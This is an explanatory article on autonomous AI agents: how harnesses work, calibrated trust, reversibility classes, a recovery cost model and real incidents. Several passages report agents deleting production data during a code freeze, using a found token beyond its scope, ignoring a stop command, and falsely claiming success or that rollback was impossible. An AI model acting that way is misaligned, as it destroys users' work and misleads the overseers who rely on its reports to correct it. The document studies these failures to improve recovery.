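# Trust in Autonomous AI Agents and the Recoverability of Their Errors

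## How an AI agent differs from software that hosts or advises

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions to complete a task and carries them out using tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a search function, a command line, an email account or a company's billing system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that AI company's models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and fields such as customer service, sales and finance for a few percent each. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an engineering article from the software company Salesforce, mentions agents that issue refunds, schedule technicians and update customer records.

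Because an agent acts, its mistakes change things outside the conversation. A programmer can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. Anyone deciding how much work to give an agent therefore has to consider both how often it makes mistakes and what can be done about them afterwards.

Much software that contains a language model is not an agent in this sense. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control the steps of the work. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as written files and sent messages.

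### One refund, three systems

Suppose an online shop charges a customer twice for one order, and she writes to ask for $60 back. Three kinds of software may be involved in handling her request.

The shop keeps its order and payment records with a cloud service, on computers it rents from another company over the internet. The service stores what the shop's staff and programs write to it and returns it on request. When it fails, the shop loses access to its records for a while (an outage) or strangers get to read them (a leak). Neither failure refunds the wrong customer, because the service has no part in deciding whether a customer gets her money. A leak can still be very hard to repair, because the shop can't take back an address that a stranger has already read. The hosting company's engineers can stop such a failure, and so can the shop's administrators when the shop has set its own access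 rules badly.

The shop may also use a chatbot that suggests replies to its staff. If the chatbot drafts a message promising the money within two days, when the shop's rule is ten, the employee handling the complaint can correct or delete it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this kind of failure informational, meaning that the user notices the error and discards the text, and no record has changed. This assumes that the employee notices. A tired employee might send the draft unread, and the shop would then have made the customer a promise that breaks its own rule. Still, a person decides whether to send the message and can stop the error by not sending it.

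An agent takes over the whole job. In Banerjee's account, it has to identify the right customer and invoice, choose the right tool, call it with the right details, update the invoice, and only then tell the customer that the refund is complete. A mistake along the way can end up in the shop's books. The agent might refund the wrong order or, in a case Banerjee raises, refund the right invoice but also alter another customer's record. The billing system accepts the instruction because the shop has authorized the agent to issue refunds. A permission check can confirm that the agent may issue refunds, but not that the shop owes this customer this sum.

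Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call such failures operational because their effects outlast the conversation. They take two examples from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and it deletes the entire database table. In the other, a personnel agent dismisses an employee when the user only wanted advice on managing poor performance. In both cases, the agent misuses access it already has.

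If the shop has set refunds to wait for approval, an employee can refuse a mistaken one. OpenAI recommends this kind of human oversight for large refunds and for payments until the company is confident that the agent is reliable. If refunds don't need approval, the money goes out immediately, and the first person to notice a mistake may be the customer, or an accountant at the end of the month. The mistake can also be hard to reconstruct. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that fills a gap with a guess typically doesn't log the assumption, and that its later steps then build on it.

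### The agent loop

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the most popular definition of an agent is "agent = model + harness". The model only produces text. To run a command or send an email, for example, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. The harness is the program around the model that recognises and carries out these requests, asks for permissions and keeps records.

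Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same cycle would work for the refund. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final message or a tool call, here perhaps a request to look up the customer's orders. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next call might check the customer's identity, and a later one might issue the $60. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls. Without the loop, the system would answer once and stop, which would make it a generator rather than an agent in the terms of *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

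The model never accesses the billing system directly, and this gives the shop a place to intervene. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it must stop. The harness does not govern everything, though. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted area in which commands run, covers only the command tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A shop that connected a payment company's tool this way would depend on whatever limits the payment company had built.

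Under this arrangement, the model also receives only its context, the text that the harness supplies. If the billing system returns an unclear reply, or the change takes a while to appear, the model cannot determine whether the refund went through without making another call.

The agent's closing message also doesn't prove that anything changed in the billing system. Banerjee describes an agent that tells a customer "I have processed your refund" while the invoice stays open, because the model never called the refund tool. The model generates its actions anew in each run, so with identical code and instructions it may call the tool in one run and only write that it has in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation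 exists in the database. A manager who supervises a refund agent only by reading its messages will miss the failures that affect the accounts most.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues formalize a related distinction. They describe an agent at any time *t* by a pair, (*E*, *W*). The epistemic state, *E*, consists of the agent's context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. The world state, *W*, consists of the changes its actions have made outside it. Anyone who controls the harness can always restore *E* by cutting the context back to an earlier point. This does not recover the computing and time already spent, but Zhai and colleagues leave these out of the state because they do not affect where to roll back to. *W* can be restored only in part, and how much depends on the action. Deleting a file the agent has just created exactly undoes the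 creation, but sending a correction after a mistaken email does not undo the email.

Restoring only the agent's context or only the outside world can cause trouble. Suppose an engineer sees that the refund agent has become confused and cuts its context back to a point before the payment. The $60 has left the shop's account, but the context no longer records it, so the agent may well pay a second time. The procedure that Zhai and colleagues propose guards against this by first undoing or offsetting the actions in the outside world, then cutting back the context, and then planning again from the current state of the world.

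Context can also lose information even when no one restores it. When a conversation in Codex grows past a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version that can omit details. A shop that may need to reverse an agent's actions therefore needs a record of them that is independent of the context, in the harness's logs and in the billing system's own entries.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

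The shop's manager cannot follow every call the agent makes. Research on trust in machines began with people in a similar position, such as pilots and plant operators. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. For AI agents, trust is a person's expectation that the agent will act as they want when they cannot check everything. Reliance is what the person actually leaves to the agent. The review separates the two because trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because they lack time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

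People also rely on systems they do not trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students compared answers from AI systems and human experts. The students rated the AI poorly, and one complaint was that it is "terrible at math". They still used it, because a student stuck at two in the morning had nobody else to ask. They trusted the experts more but turned to them less. Interviews like these cannot establish how common the pattern is, but they show how it arises. Judgements of competence shape trust, while availability and the social ease of asking do much to shape reliance.

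Trust and reliance often move together. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulator of a self-driving car on a motorway. They asked each driver eight times per drive how much they trusted the system, on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately recorded how often the drivers took back control and how closely they watched the driving. In a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and money at stake, the drivers reported less trust, took over more often and watched more. But the paper notes that earlier studies disagree about the link between trust and monitoring, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. The shop's exposure depends on reliance. A manager who says they distrust the refund agent but lets it run unchecked all weekend stands to lose as much as one who trusts it and does the same.

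Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is on a particular task. An agent may be very good at finding invoices and poor at judging a disputed charge, so the right level of trust can differ between the two. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter condition, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A manager who trusts the agent because it writes politely may happen to have the right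 level of confidence, but that confidence will not fall when the agent gets worse.

### Recovery as a substitute for reliability

Agents still fail often enough for the shop to expect errors. On CRMAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service and sales tasks that Banerjee describes, the strongest model tested completed 96% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones. The chance of at least one failure also grows with repetition, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

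The shop could wait for a better agent, or it could accept the errors and correct them. If it can find and reverse mistaken refunds cheaply, a moderately reliable agent may serve it well. Zhai and colleagues give one reason to expect that recovering from errors can't fully replace avoiding them. Neither a better planner nor a more capable model can unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. They argue that the way to reduce the harm from such errors is to change the tools or postpone the steps that nobody can undo. Recovery also can't begin until someone notices the error, which is harder when the agent wrongly reports success.

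How much this limit matters depends on how often agents take actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and because sampling single calls gives great weight to long programming jobs with many file edits. The mix of actions is quite different for a refund agent. Anthropic's worked example for testing one requires three calls: verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. The confirmation is a message to a customer, which is the kind of action Anthropic's study gives as its example of an irreversible one.

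## What makes an error recoverable

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, whereas an error is recoverable if someone who notices it can remove the harm, or compensate for it, with limited effort and expense. A mistake can have either property without the other. Suppose the refund agent deletes an invoice and the billing system keeps deleted invoices for 30 days. The deletion is reversible during that time, but an accountant who discovers it while preparing the quarterly accounts may be two months too late. If the agent instead gives a customer the wrong delivery date, nobody can unsend the message, but a correction the same afternoon may leave her no worse off.

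Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. In practice, someone also has to notice the error in time, and the repair must not destroy legitimate work that other people have done since.

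### Noticing the error in time

Companies often set the recovery window in advance by deciding how long to keep deleted data. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices. In Google's experience, people report or detect most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so there may be little case for keeping deleted data longer. But when Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the most difficult involved slow corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

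Delay makes recovery harder because wrong data spreads. If the refund agent enters a wrong address on Monday, it may be on a parcel label by Tuesday and in a tax report by the end of the month, and somebody then has to correct the label and the report as well as the original record. Gmail runs programs, most of them daily, that check its stored data for inconsistencies, and its developers count on learning of such faults within 24 hours. Similar checks could catch an agent's invoice that points to a missing customer, but they would miss a refund that the shop didn't owe, because it looks like any other refund in the books.

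### A record of the earlier state

Many actions destroy the information needed to undo them. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that modify their own harness, gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the system contains only the new value, so nobody can tell from it what the old value was, or whether the setting existed before. The harness therefore has to save both facts before it makes the change. A refund agent that overwrites a customer's bank details creates the same problem.

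Few systems in the research literature keep the records needed to reverse an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse outside effects, such as a payment, were even rarer. The survey attributes this gap to systems not recording what an action affects when it happens, which makes it impossible to reverse the effects later.

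A database needs backups of its earlier states even if it has a second live copy. Google warns that automatic copying spreads a mistaken deletion to every live copy, probably before anyone can isolate it. Backups can turn out to be empty or incomplete, so Google advises practising data restoration continuously, because only a real restoration proves that a backup works.

### Authority, and outsiders who have seen the change

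A complete record of an error may not be enough to let the person who holds it undo the error. The shop's log can show which account received the mistaken $60, but the shop cannot take the money back itself and has to ask the customer or a bank. Waghmare and Sufi similarly point out that an audit log may preserve the earlier state without giving anyone the power to restore it.

The agent itself may be able to repair its error, but it isn't always good at doing so. In *Remediation*, an essay prompted by two cases in which agents deleted users' data, Vanlightly argues that the faulty beliefs behind a mistake can also spoil the repair. An agent that thinks it has moved files into a folder that does not exist will look for them there. Vanlightly therefore favours recovery controls outside the agent and logs detailed enough for a person to carry out the repair.

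Restoring a record also doesn't undo what outsiders have learned. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They are more lenient about notifications that merely accompany a change. If an agent changes an order's status and the shop's software automatically alerts the customer, they judge the action by whether someone can restore the status. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class. The lenient reading is risky for a shop, because a customer who is told that her parcel has shipped may stay home to wait for it.

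### Work that others have done since

Even with a full record and full authority, restoring the old state can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases they had made for the purpose. In the file test, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs another writer then edited it. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four variants of the text.

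Restoring a saved copy of the whole file worked when nobody else had edited it. When someone had, restoring the copy erased that person's work in every run. A more cautious procedure restored the file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to sort out. The last procedure compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later edit whenever the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when both were on the same line.

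Other tests involved Git, which most software teams use to record successive versions of their files, called commits. In one test, the agent made a commit and a colleague then added another. The undo command went back one step, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. In another test, the agent committed while Git was partway through merging two lines of work. The undo command restored the files but not Git's markers that a merge was under way.

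In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before the action and after the reversal would have reported a perfect recovery. When the agent had changed a value in one row, the researchers used a safer, narrower method and reversed the change only if the row still held the agent's value. This preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the reversal left the newer value in place.

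These tests are few, and in all of them the writers took turns, so they do not cover a colleague who saves a file while the undo is running. They show that an ordinary undo can destroy later work, but not how often it does. Sah and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation, in which they tried to undo one change to an agent's harness while keeping a later one. Restoring a copy of the whole harness failed in all 300 tasks. Restoring only the part affected by the first change succeeded in all 300 when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when the later change affected the same part.

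*Baseline* (2025), a paper on recording the history of data, says that undoing a past operation should produce what would have happened if that operation had never occurred and all the later ones still had. That result is clear for edits to separate paragraphs of a text. It is less clear if an agent lowers a price by mistake and forty customers then order at the lower price, because nobody knows which of them would have ordered at the correct price.

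### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. Zhai and colleagues use four: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The table shows the two schemes side by side and gives an everyday example for each of the five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Looking up an order | Idempotent |
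| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Editing a private draft that has a version history | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Booking a hotel room that one can cancel for a fee | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access, which only an administrator can restore | None |
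| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Emailing a confidential price list to a competitor | Irreversible |

The two schemes agree on the most and least recoverable actions but differ on those in between. Zhai and colleagues count sending an email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put an email to an outsider in R4. Their stricter rule suits an email that reveals confidential information, which a second email cannot make secret again, but it seems too strict for one that gives a wrong delivery date. The shorter scheme has no counterpart to R3 and counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but costs too much. Merging R3 with R4 would lose a distinction that is useful to managers, who need different plans for errors that an administrator can help with and errors that nobody can fix.

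The schemes also differ in what the class describes. In the formal scheme, it describes the action, and an action *a* is reversible if an inverse, *a*⁻¹, returns the world to where it was. In the other scheme, the class also depends on who is acting and what the surrounding system has saved. A test by Waghmare and Sufi illustrates why this matters, because the same action, closing a browser tab, was recoverable in some cases and not in others. They typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When they used a box that allowed formatting, the text was lost in all three browsers.

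Zhai and colleagues use their classes to derive the overhead of reversing each kind of action if the user changes the instructions partway through. An idempotent action adds no overhead, and a reversible one adds as much as its inverse requires, typically little. A compensable action always adds some, and an irreversible one can make the new instructions impossible to satisfy in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the practical difficulty is deciding which class an action belongs to.

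### A registry of tools

Waghmare and Sufi tried to do this for real tools. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. They placed 333 tools in R0, most of which only read information. Of the other 203, they placed 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are in the irreversible class.

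The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, rating 148 tools and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. AI proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was not an independent check. The sample also deliberately included every tool in the two smallest classes. The match rate is therefore weak evidence of the registry's overall accuracy.

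Most of the disagreement was in the three middle classes, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 for tools that the registry placed in R0 or R4. Only one of the 31 tools in R1 stayed there. It is comparatively easy to recognize an action that changes nothing or one that nobody can take back. Classifying the actions in between requires assumptions about the setting, such as whether outsiders are watching and who can carry out the repair, which can't be determined from a tool's name. A company that wants its agent to act freely on "restorable" actions would have to check those assumptions in its own systems.

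Counting tools also gives a different result from counting actions. The registry puts 21% of its tools in R4, far above the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic judged irreversible. The two figures use different definitions, but a gap in that direction is plausible because programming agents read and edit files far more often than they publish or destroy things. Such uneven use weakens a shortcut that Zhai and colleagues propose. They predict how many hard-to-undo actions a run will contain from the task's reversibility ratio, which is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The prediction holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

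### Severity is a separate matter

An error can be irreversible but trivial, like a spelling mistake in a sent email, or fully reversible but serious, like a fault that shuts down a hospital's booking system for a day. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep their classes separate from severity, noting that a compensable action can still harm people before the compensation arrives. In Anthropic's study, an AI model rated the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, separately from whether they were irreversible. Automatic meeting reminders, which nobody can unsend, averaged 1.7. Installing fixes on live websites averaged 3.6, although engineers can often restore the previous version.

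Merging the two into one scale causes trouble. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire that sorts the Canadian government's automated decision systems into four impact levels. An older version distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" at the bottom to "irreversible and perpetual" at the top. A wrongly stopped benefit payment is hard to place on that scale. The office can reinstate it within weeks and pay the arrears, which would make the decision reversible and brief, but by then the recipient may have lost her home. The May 2026 version defines the levels by the size of the impact and treats reversibility and duration as further factors.

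A scoring system can also mislead in the other direction. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores near 1, a compensation that leaves a loss scores less, and an action with an outside side effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. A refund followed by a confirmation email therefore scores 0 because nobody can recall the email, even if the shop could easily get the money back. Kang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of recoverability, not overall safety. It is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't measure how much the lowest-scoring step matters.

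### What better recovery is worth

A simple model keeps the quantities apart. Let *p* be the chance that an action is an error, *r* the chance that recovery succeeds, *c* the cost of a successful recovery, and *L* the loss if recovery fails. Then:

expected cost per action = *p* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*]

Severity affects expected cost mainly through *L*, and recoverability affects it through *r* and *c*. Suppose 1% of actions are errors, a recovery costs $50 and an unrecovered error costs $20,000. If recovery succeeds 95% of the time, the expected cost is 0.01 × (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 20,000), or about $10.50 per action. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% of errors that are not recovered. Raising *r* to 0.99 reduces the expected cost to about $2.50 per action.

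To get the same saving at the old recovery rate, the company would have to cut errors from 1% of actions to about 0.24%. Which is easier depends on the system, but better backups may well be cheaper than an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes. Halving *c*, the cost of each recovery, would save only 24 cents per action here.

The result depends on *L* being much larger than *c*. If a mistaken refund of $60 takes $50 of staff time to recover, raising *r* from 0.95 to 0.99 saves less than half a cent per action, and the shop might sensibly choose not to pursue the money. Cutting the error rate to 0.24% would still remove about three-quarters of the cost. Recovery is therefore most valuable where failure is expensive, but it is often hardest to arrange in those cases.

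### Where the model breaks down

The formula gives an average, which can hide the danger of one error repeated many times. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices. If its errors are unrelated, it will make about 100 by the figures above, five of them unrecoverable, at a total expected cost of about $105,000. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance that the agent misreads a rule and applies the misreading to every invoice. If recovery then succeeds or fails for the whole batch, the expected cost is still $105,000, but it includes a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $200 million, which would ruin a shop that could absorb a $105,000 loss.

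When an agent repeats an error, the repetition also affects the cost of each repair and whether all the repairs can be finished in time. If the log lists every affected invoice, one program may correct them all, which lowers the cost per repair. But if employees have to telephone 10,000 customers, they will not correct every error before the recovery window closes.

The model also includes only the costs that its user chooses to enter. When the refund agent alters the wrong customer's record, the shop may enter only the cost of correcting it, even though the customer spends weeks disputing a debt she does not owe. The reversibility classes have a similar gap. In R2, the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts, accepts the difference between the old state and the repaired one, so an error can count as compensated even if the person it harmed has not accepted that difference.

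Finally, *r* falls as detection is delayed, so it is not a fixed property of a system. Suppose a restoration procedure works 99 times in 100 while backups exist, but the backups expire after 30 days and one error in ten is found after that. The true recovery rate is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and the expected cost in the example rises from about $2.50 to about $22 per action. Improving the restoration procedure would barely help, so the company would do better to find errors sooner or keep its backups longer.

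## What recovery has looked like after real agent errors

The cost formula depends on *r*, the chance that recovery succeeds, which nobody has measured for AI agents in everyday use. The closest substitute comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collects 290 public complaints about agents misusing their access to files and notes, where possible, whether the user got the files back.

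### 290 reports of misused files

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most of the reports, 205, are bug reports on GitHub, where developers share code and track problems. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

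The researchers then sorted the 290 reports by what each one established. In 158, harm had occurred. Another 49 described an attack that someone had shown to work, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating harm. The figures on damage and recovery come from the first two groups, 207 reports, so they mix accidents with staged attacks. To label the reports, the researchers worked through 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

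Overwriting was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets such as passwords (17%). Some of the mistakes were tiny, such as when an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats a bare "~" as shorthand for that directory. In 42% of the reports, the harm affected files outside the project the agent was working on.

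In the reports that show whether recovery was possible, 31% of the errors were easy to repair, for example with a single Git command, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The other 40% were unrecoverable, causing either total losses (23%), such as personal documents with no backup, or partial losses (17%), such as recent work that the user had not yet committed to Git.

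The agents rarely helped much. In the reports that make the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. One announced that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file. In 21% of cases the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false statements, including invented recovery steps. Users noticed the harm far more often, and did so immediately in 83% of the reports that include this information. That figure is probably too high for agent errors in general, because users don't report errors they never notice.

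Most errors had more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's mistakes contributed to the error in 168 of the 290 reports, and the harness's shortcomings in 218. In 80, the agent's actions went through unreviewed, which the researchers link to approval fatigue.

### What public reports cannot show

The 40% describes errors that people chose to write about. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds will rarely complain, but someone who has lost a dissertation may well. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful errors, of which 900 are easy to repair and 100 are unrecoverable. If people report 1% of the easy cases and 10% of the unrecoverable ones, the public record will contain nine easy cases and ten unrecoverable ones. More than half of the reports would then describe permanent loss, although only a tenth of the errors caused it.

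Other gaps in the reports bias the figure in the opposite direction. Slow corruption that nobody has discovered goes unreported, and a company that loses customer data may choose not to disclose it. The earlier bias is probably stronger for deleted files, since people usually notice when they are gone, but the reports don't contain enough information to confirm this.

The reports also can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Copilot for 28, but this may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. It also doesn't make sense to combine the 40% with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, because Anthropic counted all actions, most of which were not errors.

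Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Press reports of individual cases like this one cannot provide a recovery rate, but they do show in detail how people got their data back or failed to.

### Replit: a false report that recovery was impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. About nine days into the project, he had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

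According to SaaStr's account, the agent received empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles. The commands reached live data because Replit used the same database for testing changes and running the app, which Lemkin had never imagined.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July, a day after announcing the deletion, Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work" (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Fortune (2025) wrote that he had recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. His own post is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

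Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. Replit's introductory guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject, according to SaaStr, but it answered confidently anyway. It was also unreliable about the damage, mentioning "months of work" in its apology when Lemkin had begun the project little more than a week earlier.

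Lemkin recovered the database because Replit had kept earlier versions that the agent's commands did not destroy, and because he tried the rollback despite what the agent had told him. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. A less persistent user might have started again from nothing while a good copy still existed.

SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company also separated test databases from live ones and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. According to Replit's current help page, *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for a live database, so they have to discover a deletion within a week, even if the agent misreports it.

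### PocketOS: backups that seemed to be gone

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system. The company's founder described what happened next in a public post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

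The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

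Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so the outcome depended on recovery. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

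Crane published his post that Saturday, and Railway had restored the data by the end of the weekend, though many readers took the loss to be permanent. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two men were in contact. PocketOS had still waited about two days for it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS would still have had to reconcile the recovered data with the bookings that its customers had re-entered by hand.

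Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why the backups seemed to be gone. The agent's command triggered further deletions that made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. But Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copies the company used for PocketOS.

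The agent's use of the API also mattered. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the customer could cancel it during that time. The API had no such delay. If the agent had used the website, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself instead of waiting for Railway. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

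Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one project or even one environment, and concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious. Railway is the better authority on which tokens it offered, but none of the kinds Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single task such as managing web addresses, which was all Crane wanted.

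Crane also printed what he calls the agent's confession, a message listing the safety rules it had broken. Models produce such explanations on request, and the explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted. The command that deleted the volume is stronger evidence, and both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce it.

This was an R3 error in Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scheme, meaning that the injured party could not repair it without someone else's help. Other Railway customers may not be able to count on the same help. In the company's support forum, docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS rescue in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same check of Railway's disaster backups. In another thread, *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, Railway's automated assistant told a customer that the company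 had no internal snapshots unless the customer had switched backups on. That contradicts Abdelwahab, who writes that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. The assistant may have been wrong, but a customer who believed it would have stopped asking, as Lemkin nearly did.

### The OpenClaw inbox: an instruction that dropped out

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had gained her trust. She had told it to confirm before acting.

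When Yue's agent worked on her real inbox, its context filled up and the harness compressed it. The compression removed her instruction along with other details, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had seen no sign of this problem with the test inbox. Zhong and colleagues found the same fault, an instruction lost when a long session was shortened, in 28 of their reports.

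The agent then began clearing out old messages in bulk. Yue saw this on her phone and told it to stop, but it continued. She had to run to her Mac mini, which hosted the agent, and shut down its processes there. The number of messages she lost depended on how fast she could reach the computer, so a stop button on her phone that worked independently of the conversation would have limited the damage.

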